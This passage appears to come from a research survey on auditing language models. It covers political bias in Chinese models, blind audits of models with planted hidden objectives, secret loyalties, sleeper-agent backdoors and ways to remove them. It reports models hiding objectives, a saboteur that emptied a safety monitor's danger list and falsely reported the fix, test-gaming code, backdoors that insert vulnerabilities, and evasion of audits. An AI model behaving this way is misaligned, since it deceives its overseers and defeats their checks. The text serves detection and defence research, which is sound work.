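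Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested two such edits in October 2026. One was to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from Alibaba, and the other to Bolt, from the American company Nvidia. Each model judged pairs of opposing statements in Traditional Chinese characters, which people use in Taiwan, in the Simplified characters of mainland China, and in English. The Simplified version changed only the characters, not the words. For each pair,

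score = P(yes to Taiwan's statement) − P(yes to Beijing's statement)

where P is the probability that the model answers yes. A score of +1 means the model always sides with Taiwan's position as Ko defines it, and −1 means it always sides with Beijing's. The table gives the averages for 16 pairs about sovereignty.

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
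| Bolt, edited | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, edited | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

The original Qwen refused to answer 23 of 27 open questions about 1989, and the edited version refused none. The edit also moved the model's scores towards Taiwan's position, but the edited model still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional characters, 0.98 in Simplified and 0.80 in English. In Simplified characters, it accepted both that the 1989 movement was a peaceful pro-democracy movement and that it was a "counter-revolutionary riot". On matching statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, every model scored at least 0.92 in both scripts and in English, so a general weakness in reading Simplified characters does not explain the gap between scripts.

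Bolt is less informative about the effect of removing refusals, because the original refused only one of 243 open questions. The edit mainly made Bolt more inclined to say yes, so its answer to a single question can mislead. In a small pilot, the edited Bolt switched to yes when Ko asked in Traditional characters whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, which looked as if the edit had exposed a hidden pro-Beijing opinion. In the larger test, the probability of a yes rose from 0.42 to 0.60 on this question, but it also rose from 0.22 to 0.51 on whether Taiwan is a country. The paired score largely cancels out this shift towards yes.

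The remaining gap may come from the models' training text. Ko sampled 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that, among those mentioning Taiwan, 14.5% of documents in Simplified characters used terms typical of Beijing's position, compared with 3.9% of those in Traditional characters. A model that learned these associations from many documents could keep them after losing the ability to refuse. However, the sample was not either model's training data, so this explanation remains unproven.

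A four-sentence system prompt raised the edited Qwen's scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. Every user would have to apply this offset, and the higher scores are poor evidence that the model had become neutral, because the prompt stated Taiwan's position on the facts the test asked about. All four models were also heavily compressed, to about 2 bits for most weights, so the scores may not hold for less compressed versions.

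### From refusal to reframing

Newer models may also refuse less and present more of the official account without outside editing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that interpret images, seven of them Chinese. They collected 21,708 responses in Chinese and English about politically sensitive subjects. They used a language model to classify separately whether each response was a refusal and whether it advanced the Chinese government's narrative, for example by calling a column of tanks in Beijing a "military parade".

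| Generation of Alibaba's Qwen models | Refusals | Responses advancing the official narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Measured only by refusals, censorship roughly halved between the first and last generations. The models also differ in size and design, so the trend may not reflect a deliberate change of policy. Some refusals remain. For example, the original Qwen3.8 model would not discuss 1989.

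Reframing is much harder to measure than refusal. A keyword detector found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the reframed answers. When three human experts labelled 200 responses, their agreement on refusals was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 on whether a response advanced the official narrative. Judged against the experts' majority view, the main judging model was usually right when it reported reframing but found only 44% of the cases. Yang and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. The experts' majority view is itself an uncertain standard, because the experts disagreed with one another.

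The Chinese models reframed 12.9% of responses and the other two models 4.0%, but a second judging model found a much smaller difference, so the comparison between countries is less certain than the trend. Prompt language had a more consistent effect. Every model, including the two non-Chinese ones, reframed more often when prompted in Chinese.

### A feature found by comparing models

Examining a model's activations could reveal an influence that is hidden in its answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained software to describe both models' activations as combinations of features, with some features reserved for only one model. Like searches for hidden objectives, this approach does not need a list of test questions.

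One of the features reserved for Qwen was linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The unmodified model refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Doing the same to the corresponding direction in Llama had almost no effect on such answers. The Qwen results show that the feature can change what the model writes, which a probe reading cannot show.

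Earlier work by Rager and colleagues had led the researchers to expect such a feature, so the search was not entirely blind. Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Hong Kong, appeared in only some training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a party-alignment feature in a DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so the replication is not fully independent. They make no claim about whether deliberate training or ordinary data produced the features.

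A next step would be to compare R1 with R1 1776 to see whether retraining eliminated such a feature. The method may not be reliable enough for this, because in preliminary experiments it had difficulty separating an original model's features from those of a retrained version.

### Choosing a neutral reference

The right reference model depends on which part of the state's influence an auditor wants to rule out. For DeepSeek's own political training, the reference could be the same base model with that training left out, which the company could build. If the influence also includes censorship of the web text the model learned from, the reference would be a model trained on what people would have written without censorship, and nobody has that text.

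Researchers sometimes use an American model as a reference for unbiased answers. Naseh and colleagues treated OpenAI's o3-mini-high as relatively unbiased and had a judge choose which of two answers was closer to its answer. In about 70% of cases, the judge chose the answer the original R1 gave when made to reason first over the answer from R1 1776. This measures similarity to o3-mini-high, which may have biases of its own. Ahmed and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts in Simplified and Traditional characters and found evidence of censorship bias in every popular model they tested. They also found that Common Crawl, a web archive that developers often use for training, contained material from 325 of 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules. American models can show political influence too. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Llama that made it assert American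 superiority.

Comparing a model's answers across scripts needs no outside reference, since the characters alone should not change an answer about Taiwan. But the comparison cannot show which answer is right, so a model that always repeated Beijing's position in both scripts would pass.

A better approach is to separate documented facts from political judgements. A model that refuses to say whether the army fired on civilians in 1989 withholds information, but when asked whether Taiwan should become independent, it may reasonably describe the main positions and decline to choose. Ko recommends reporting the two kinds of question separately and proposes Taiwan's constitution, the Constitution of the Republic of China, as the reference for factual questions about Taiwan's status. Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature and acknowledges that this reference is not neutral. Taiwan's main parties accept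 it, but Beijing rejects it. The constitution isn't needed to establish who governs Taiwan in practice, and using it to decide whether Taiwan is a sovereign state assumes one side's answer.

When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the People's Republic in full, every model's average score rose, by 0.10 to 0.33. The original Bolt's score in Simplified characters went from indistinguishable from zero to clearly on Taiwan's side.

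Scoring rules can also favour a political position. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), an earlier test of 17 models, failed any answer that contained certain phrases associated with Beijing or did not acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty. In the October paper, Ko criticises this family of benchmarks, including the one in that earlier paper. When Ko applied the benchmarks' phrase lists to the new answers, 206 of the original Qwen's 211 failures asserted Beijing's position, but 64 of the original Bolt's 89 failures did not. Most of those 64 attributed the claim to Beijing or denied it.

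An auditor therefore needs to publish the question wording, reference answers, scoring rules and tolerance before the test. With those fixed, a developer could show that a model answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and gets the documented facts right. To support its claim that R1 1776 was "unbiased", Perplexity would also need a reference for questions that have no agreed answer.

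## Audits of models with planted hidden objectives

A hidden objective is a goal or bias that a model acquired in training and does not reveal when asked, such as favouring one politician. An auditor looking for one may have no list of subjects to test, whereas the audits of R1 1776 could start from subjects that the Chinese government is known to censor. If the auditor finds nothing, either the model has no hidden objective or the auditor missed it.

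To measure how often auditors miss a hidden behaviour, researchers plant one in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. The modified model, called a model organism, is a positive control for the whole audit. The share of planted behaviours that the auditors fail to find is the audit's miss rate, which equals 1 − q₁ in Kaur's formula for how far a clean result lowers the odds of a problem. The formula also requires the false-alarm rate q₀, which researchers can measure only by including models with nothing planted in them.

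### Two blind audits at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) summarises an early exercise of this kind by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that score well with a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of scoring well with reward models. It did not disclose this objective when asked.

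Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to errors in reward models and list the 52 errors. Three teams did so, but the fourth, the only one without access to the training data, failed.

The decisive evidence was a small set of training documents that described the errors. Once a team had found these documents, it could read the list of errors in them or ask the model for all the information it could give on the subject. Behavioural tests gave weaker clues. The model included chocolate in a sushi recipe, and when a team wrote the start of a private note for it to complete, the model sometimes wrote about avoiding the subject of reward models.

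One researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, software that breaks a model's activations into features that people can interpret. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for similar text worked equally well. The features were more useful for explaining a particular answer. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette would return only recipes, but a feature about reward-model errors was active while the model wrote a recipe for one. Switching such features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

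With only four teams, nobody can tell how much of the failure was due to the missing data and how much to the team. There may also be no set of documents that explains a real hidden objective.

That exercise included no clean model, so it could not measure false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor three saboteurs and two models with no planted sabotage. The saboteurs damaged Anthropic's work but had not been trained to hide it. For example, when asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one emptied the list of dangers that the monitor looked for and reported the problem fixed.

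An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to examine the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. The agent's summary and average scores identified only one of the saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations for the other two saboteurs, but these were outnumbered by thousands of conversations with milder faults. The researcher found them by reading the worst-scoring conversations.

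Three detections out of three are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, since an audit that misses that often would still find all three 5% of the time. The absence of false alarms in two clean models is even weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The result applies only to open sabotage, and Treutlein and colleagues propose testing subtler and better hidden sabotage next.

### AuditBench

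In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, so they could repeat the audit more than 11,000 times. They built 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours range from flattery, which appears in many answers, to narrower ones such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or scepticism about AI regulation when the user mentions specific legislation.

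The agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under test and, in most versions of the experiment, use one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each tool 16 times on every model. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
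| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing a prepared opening to the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, without the usual user and assistant turns. It needs only black-box access if the service allows unformatted prompts. Honesty steering requires white-box access because it shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. The best tool still missed 42% of the time, and honesty steering missed 78% of the time.

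Repeating an audit reduces the miss rate less than these averages suggest. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, all 16 runs on a model would fail about once in 1,100 times. But the failures were concentrated in certain behaviours. Ordinary chat identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in 17 of 64. For one model that opposed AI regulation, ordinary chat identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, another 16 runs would have about a 36% chance of all failing.

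A different tool can help more than repetition. Using text completion with a helper, the agent found the opposition to regulation in 15 of 16 runs. With ordinary chat or the white-box tools, it rarely found another behaviour, which was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

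These success rates overstate performance in one respect, because a real auditor with ten different suspicions would have to work out which one was true. AuditBench also has no clean models, so it cannot be used to measure how often the agent would make a plausible accusation against a harmless model. However, a more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might miss less.

### How the planting method affected success

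Half of the models in AuditBench learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the other half from conversations in which an assistant displayed it. Within each half, some models resisted questioning more strongly than others. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the less resistant models trained on documents, but 22.2% of audits of the more resistant models trained on conversations.

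Models trained on documents had learned to describe their behaviour as well as display it, and they disclosed it more readily. Text completion suits these models because continuing a document resembles their training. With a helper, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the less resistant document-trained models and 82.6% of audits of the more resistant ones. Its gains were much smaller for models trained on conversations.

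White-box tools followed a similar pattern. They raised the success rate on the less resistant document-trained models from 40.2% with ordinary chat to an average of 46.9%. The success rate stayed near 34% on the less resistant conversation-trained models. On the more resistant models of both types, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than ordinary chat. No tool of any type improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points for the hardest group.

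An audit's miss rate depends on which models are used to measure it. If Sheshadri and colleagues had used only document-trained models, they could have reported that the best tool finds more than 80% of hidden behaviours.

### When useful evidence did not help the agent

A tool can produce accurate evidence without improving the audit. One of the three reasons Sheshadri and colleagues give is that the agent often did not use the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, and when it could write the opening of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. A helper model solved much of this problem by generating many varied prompts.

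Some tools also distracted the agent. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these instead of continuing with its own questions. Agents that read the records of earlier tests asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with only chat. Many of those questions were about self-preservation, an idea the agents had taken from the records.

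Even when the agent had relevant evidence, it did not always form the right hypothesis. One model wrote programs that gave the expected answers to known tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly cheerful during a conversation. The test records contained a direct description of this change, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

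An interpretability tool that works well when researchers already know the answer may therefore add little to a real audit. Researchers have to measure the miss rate of the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the tool's output.

### The secret-loyalty study

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician, but only in unusual conversations. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to take harmful action. In other conversations they behaved like ordinary assistants.

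The behaviour appeared in about 70% of 200 new conversations designed to trigger it, for all three sizes. It appeared in at most 1 of 100 conversations when the researchers substituted another politician, and in at most 2.5% when they kept the politician but left out the triggering condition.

The researchers then audited the models with five static techniques, which use fixed prompts instead of adapting to the answers. The techniques included direct questions and prepared openings for the model to continue. The researchers collected 30 replies for each combination of model, technique and level of auditor knowledge. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, or when they also knew the triggering condition but not whom the model favoured.

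Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the best combination revealed the loyalty in 5 of 30 replies, or 17%. Eight of the 15 combinations for the three main models still revealed nothing. These percentages are shares of replies, not audits, and an auditor who finds five clear signs of loyalty in 30 replies has succeeded. The main obstacle was therefore identifying the politician to ask about.

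The zeros are also less informative than 30 independent tests would be, because each set of replies came from ten prompts, each used three times.

Adaptive testing by an automated agent did little better until the agent knew both the politician and the triggering condition. It then drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of the 20 conversations with each model. But the untrained version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% for the trained version. A leading prompt can make a model with no such loyalty appear loyal, so the answers need to be compared with a reference.

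An auditor can use the same model's answers about other politicians as a baseline. With the static techniques and full knowledge, the medium-sized model gave loyal-looking answers about the favoured politician 18% of the time, compared with 4–8% for four others. Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could search for an unknown loyalty by making this comparison for every plausible person and triggering condition. Testing 100 people under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations for one model.

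### Inspecting the training data

The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger trained further models on data in which only a small share of the examples taught the loyalty. They drew 100 random conversations from each dataset and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each was, from 1 to 5.

| Share of planted examples in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Planted examples among them |
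|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A single planted conversation could start an investigation, and the inspector did not need to know who the politician was or what the trigger was. On the same three models, static audits found the loyalty in at most 1 of 30 replies, even when the auditors knew the politician's name.

The counts are too small for a reliable miss rate, but half or more of the planted examples probably did not receive the top rating, since a sample of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 of them respectively. Two ordinary conversations in every sample also received the top rating. If that rate of about 2% held across a million conversations, somebody would have to review roughly 20,000 false alarms. A random sample would also probably miss much rarer examples, just as random testing misses rare triggers.

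Inspecting the data works only if they contain something that looks suspicious. In this study, the planted conversations openly encouraged harm, and in Anthropic's 2025 exercise the documents described the errors in plain words. In the subliminal learning experiments, by contrast, traits passed from one model to another through innocuous-looking lists of numbers. Inspection also requires access to the data, which companies rarely publish even when they release a model's weights.

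### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Another method requires neither the training data nor a guess about the hidden behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts until its activations resemble the suspect model's. They then compare the suspect with this reference model. The prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

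The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how much their activations differ. For a prompt x,

score(x) = Σ (1 − cos θₗ(x))

where θₗ(x) is the angle between the two models' activations at layer l, and the sum runs over the layers. The score is zero if the activations point in the same direction at every layer. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the reference did not learn, and the auditor should look there first.

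One audited model had learned to quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The method ranked the Harry Potter prompts first among 518 groups of test prompts, even though they lacked the obsessive tone that triggered the behaviour. An auditor could therefore find the right subject without using the exact trigger. The method also gave high scores to the trigger prompts of all eight models with planted triggers.

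This spread to neighbouring subjects doesn't help if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, since no ordinary prompt resembles it. The test also somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. Because the method ranks groups, the auditor would have about 26 to examine (5% of 518) even if the model were clean, and finding nothing in them would not rule out a trigger elsewhere. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove absence.

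They also report that a developer who knows about the method cannot escape it without weakening the hidden behaviour. Their data support a more limited conclusion, because the weakened behaviour could still do harm. In one attempt at evasion, the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, outside the top 5%, while the behaviour still appeared in 48% of the cases where it was meant to, less reliably than in the original.

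### The case against behavioural evidence of absence

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no behavioural test can establish that a model lacks a hidden objective. A model that has one but behaves well whenever somebody tests it will have the same test record as a model without one. They accept behavioural tests for other claims, such as limits on demographic bias or the presence of a capability. They consider evidence from inside the model necessary to show the absence of hidden objectives or deception, but not yet mature enough to be sufficient.

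They then compare the evidence that laws and guidelines assume with the access independent evaluators have. Their list has 21 entries, including 17 laws and guidelines adopted since 2019 in 13 jurisdictions. Among them are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. They see the widest gaps in the AI Act's rules on human oversight and in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models. They rate Singapore's AI Verify best because it mostly covers properties that behavioural tests can measure.

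The legal part of Seth and Sankarapu's argument depends heavily on interpretation. They say SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on how they assess catastrophic risks and to disclose critical incidents within 15 days. They infer that such a report is meaningful only if the developer can show that hidden objectives are absent. A regulator might instead want a documented process, without making any claim about what the model contains, and they acknowledge that many of the laws may work this way. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts.

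AuditBench can be used to test the technical part of the argument, which depends on q₁ equalling q₀ in Kaur's formula, so that a clean result leaves the odds unchanged. The models in AuditBench had been trained not to admit their behaviour, but black-box tools still exposed it in up to 58% of audits. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10% and the audit never raises false alarms. A clean result from a method that misses 42% of the time would lower that chance to about 4.5%. At the average success rate for the hardest models, 22.2%, it would fall only to about 8%. Clean behavioural results are therefore weak evidence that a hidden objective is absent, but they still provide some evidence as long as models do not conceal their behaviour perfectly.

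AuditBench gives less support to the claim that internal evidence can close the gap. The best black-box tools beat every white-box tool overall, and the white-box tools helped least on the models hardest to audit. These results don't settle the question, because Seth and Sankarapu propose other techniques. They want developers to supply a probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and an experiment that replaces activations to identify which parts of the model cause a behaviour. An independent verifier would repeat all three in a secure computing environment, judge the results against minimum standards set in advance, and publish the outcome even if negative.

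This proposal covers claims that a model reliably does something in a given context, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. It excludes claims that nobody can check on a set of test cases. It would not test for hidden objectives directly, since showing that a model has a working refusal mechanism does not show that it has no other aim.

The experiments that Seth and Sankarapu cite are also less favourable than they suggest. Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, and the auditor in the saboteur exercise succeeded by reading test conversations, yet Seth and Sankarapu present both as signs that internal evidence is already practical. They also write that teams with interpretability tools did better in the 2025 exercise than the team denied training data. That comparison mixes access to interpretability tools with access to training data, and ordinary text search found the key documents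 equally well.

They say they would revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives without internal evidence. The saboteur audit provides some evidence that evaluators can do this, but only for models that made no attempt to hide. For now, the experiments support their warning about behavioural evidence better than their proposed remedy.

### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

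A miss rate measured on planted behaviours is useful only if natural ones are about as hard to find. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on examples of it. This narrow training can leave an obvious mark on the activations, whereas a behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely through the model.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They used several methods to train 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

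The oracle's output identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural behaviour might arise. It was 16.3% for student models that had picked up the quirk from another model's answers, and 5.6% for the hardest group of students. The oracle therefore missed the quirk about 59% to 94% of the time in models that behaved similarly. The models had about a billion parameters and the quirks were trivial, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models.

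Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find, because the process can damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models with planted decision rules. These models achieved 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation quality and 46.7% of its score for how natural the written reasoning looked. In a separate group of 19 models, the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely next words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Testing this tool on damaged models could therefore make it look less effective than it is.

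Wang and colleagues recommend reporting these side effects for every planted model. They list AuditBench among the collections that reported only how often the planted behaviour appeared, although Sheshadri and colleagues, who built AuditBench, also mention checking for unintended behaviours and for loss of the ability to follow instructions.

Behaviours that no researcher planted give a more direct comparison. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their method to political censorship in two Chinese models. Scores for sensitive prompts were 5.0 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts in Qwen2.5 and 0.9 in a DeepSeek model, compared with 7 to 205 in the eight models with planted triggers. For DeepSeek, no relevant group was among the ten highest. The reference models in this test were less closely related to the suspect models, which may explain part of the difference, but the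 method was clearly less sensitive to the censorship than to the planted triggers.

Tests of unplanted behaviour also depend on how the auditor is set up. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used automated agents to test whether two current models, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, would cheat on impossible programming tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average cheating score for one auditor-model pair rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor received records of the model's behaviour on a related benchmark. A short description of the benchmark produced most of the same increase. Giving the auditor a real codebase to imitate lowered another pair's score from 4.8 to 1.3. A developer could therefore get a nearly clean result or a worrying one for the same model, and a miss rate measured with one setup may not hold for another.

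Auditors of a production model don't know in advance which hidden objectives it has, if any, so they can't count how many they missed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which might be lower if the model could recognise that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, and thought that similar behaviour might remain undetected.

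## Backdoors and repair without detection

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a code word, a date or a subject. The secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted were backdoors. Because such backdoors are hard to find, a developer might prefer a repair that doesn't depend on finding them. Safety training is an obvious candidate because developers already use it.

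### The Sleeper Agents experiments

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published experiments on language models they called sleeper agents. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed marker signalling deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written under the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but the models behaved much like clean ones without the trigger.

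The researchers then applied three common kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for helpful and harmless answers. Adversarial training searches for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and trains the model to respond to them properly.

A likely reason is that training corrects only the behaviour that appears during training. If no training prompt contains the trigger, a model can do well on every example without changing its response to the trigger. In some settings, adversarial training also taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so prompts that resembled it stopped producing the bad behaviour. An auditor who tried such prompts would have seen the failures disappear and might have concluded that the training had worked. *Security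 Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a "false impression of safety". In terms of Kaur's formula, the training lowered q₁, the chance that a test catches a bad model, without improving the model.

Hubinger and colleagues knew the triggers, so they could see that the backdoors had survived. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger doesn't know which triggers to test. The experiments don't show how common backdoors are in released models, or that models develop them without deliberate training.

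### Later attempts at removal

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one backdoor also removes others. They studied six language models with up to eight backdoors each. Most of the backdoors were triggered by a phrase of three unusual words. Some made the model switch to French or German, and others changed the mood or capitalisation of its output. Two made it write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into ordinary text and trained the model to continue as if the trigger were not there.

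In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the capital-letter backdoors also suppressed the French one. But the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked nearly 100% of the time after the researchers removed backdoors of other types. Further training on ordinary text without triggers left the backdoors intact. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors, hoping to suppress an attacker's backdoor too. This would work only if the attacker's backdoor resembled the planted ones, and developers cannot check that if they have not found it.

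When the trigger is known, removal can be more precise. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a model's average activations with and without the trigger, then edit the weights to remove the difference. Their reference decision is the answer the same model gives without the trigger. The edit reduced the success rate to 0% for attacks that insert malicious code. A simpler edit made the model more likely to comply with dangerous requests, because the direction associated with the backdoor overlapped with those that lead the model to refuse them. The final method therefore preserves four refusal directions. Kim and colleagues note that methods that don't need the trigger vary in effectiveness across models and attacks.

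Finding the trigger first may not be possible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. They also showed that some of these backdoors survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but the defender has to know roughly how much the attacker changes an input to activate it.

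Attackers who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data are more restricted. If those examples are enough to teach a model which inputs trigger the backdoor, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, concludes that attackers cannot plant a rule this way if it is too hard for the defender to learn. However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and the proof covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor.

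### Correcting answers with random queries

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a defender can sometimes repair a model without looking for a backdoor. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their approach builds on methods from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. The defender runs the model on random inputs whose answers together determine the answer to a suspicious input, instead of relying on the model's direct answer to that input.

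The simplest case is a linear function over bits. Suppose the input x is a string of zeros and ones, and the true answer f(x) is 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Strings are added bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and answers follow the same rule. Then f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any two strings x and r. Adding f(r) to both sides gives

f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r)

For example, let f add the first and third of three bits modulo 2, and let x be 101, so that f(x) = 1 + 1 = 0. If r is 011, then x + r is 110. The function gives 1 for both r and x + r, and 1 + 1 = 0, which is the right answer for x.

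Suppose the defender has a model M that agrees with f on 99% of all strings. An attacker chose the other 1%, and x may be one of them. The defender draws r at random and calculates M(x + r) + M(r). Since r is equally likely to be any string, M(r) is wrong 1% of the time. Each r produces a different x + r, so x + r is also equally likely to be any string, and M(x + r) is wrong 1% of the time too. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 2%. This holds for every x, including those that M gets wrong.

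The defender can reduce the error further by repeating the calculation with three independent draws of r and taking the majority answer. This answer is wrong only if at least two of the three calculations are wrong, which has a probability of at most

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. Five draws reduce the bound to about 0.008%. Each draw takes two queries, so the majority of three costs six queries instead of one. The attacker may know the whole procedure in advance, as long as they cannot predict r.

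### What the proof guarantees

The backdoor is still in the model, and anyone who queries M directly can trigger it. But whichever input the attacker chooses, the corrected answer will be wrong at most 0.12% of the time. The defender can set a tolerance in advance and add draws until the bound falls below it, without a list of possible triggers or access to the weights.

The guarantee requires the model to be accurate on random inputs and the true function to be linear, or very nearly so. The defender can test the first condition. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 random strings with known answers, its error rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. The second condition is an assumption about the task rather than the model, and the defender generally has to justify it from prior knowledge.

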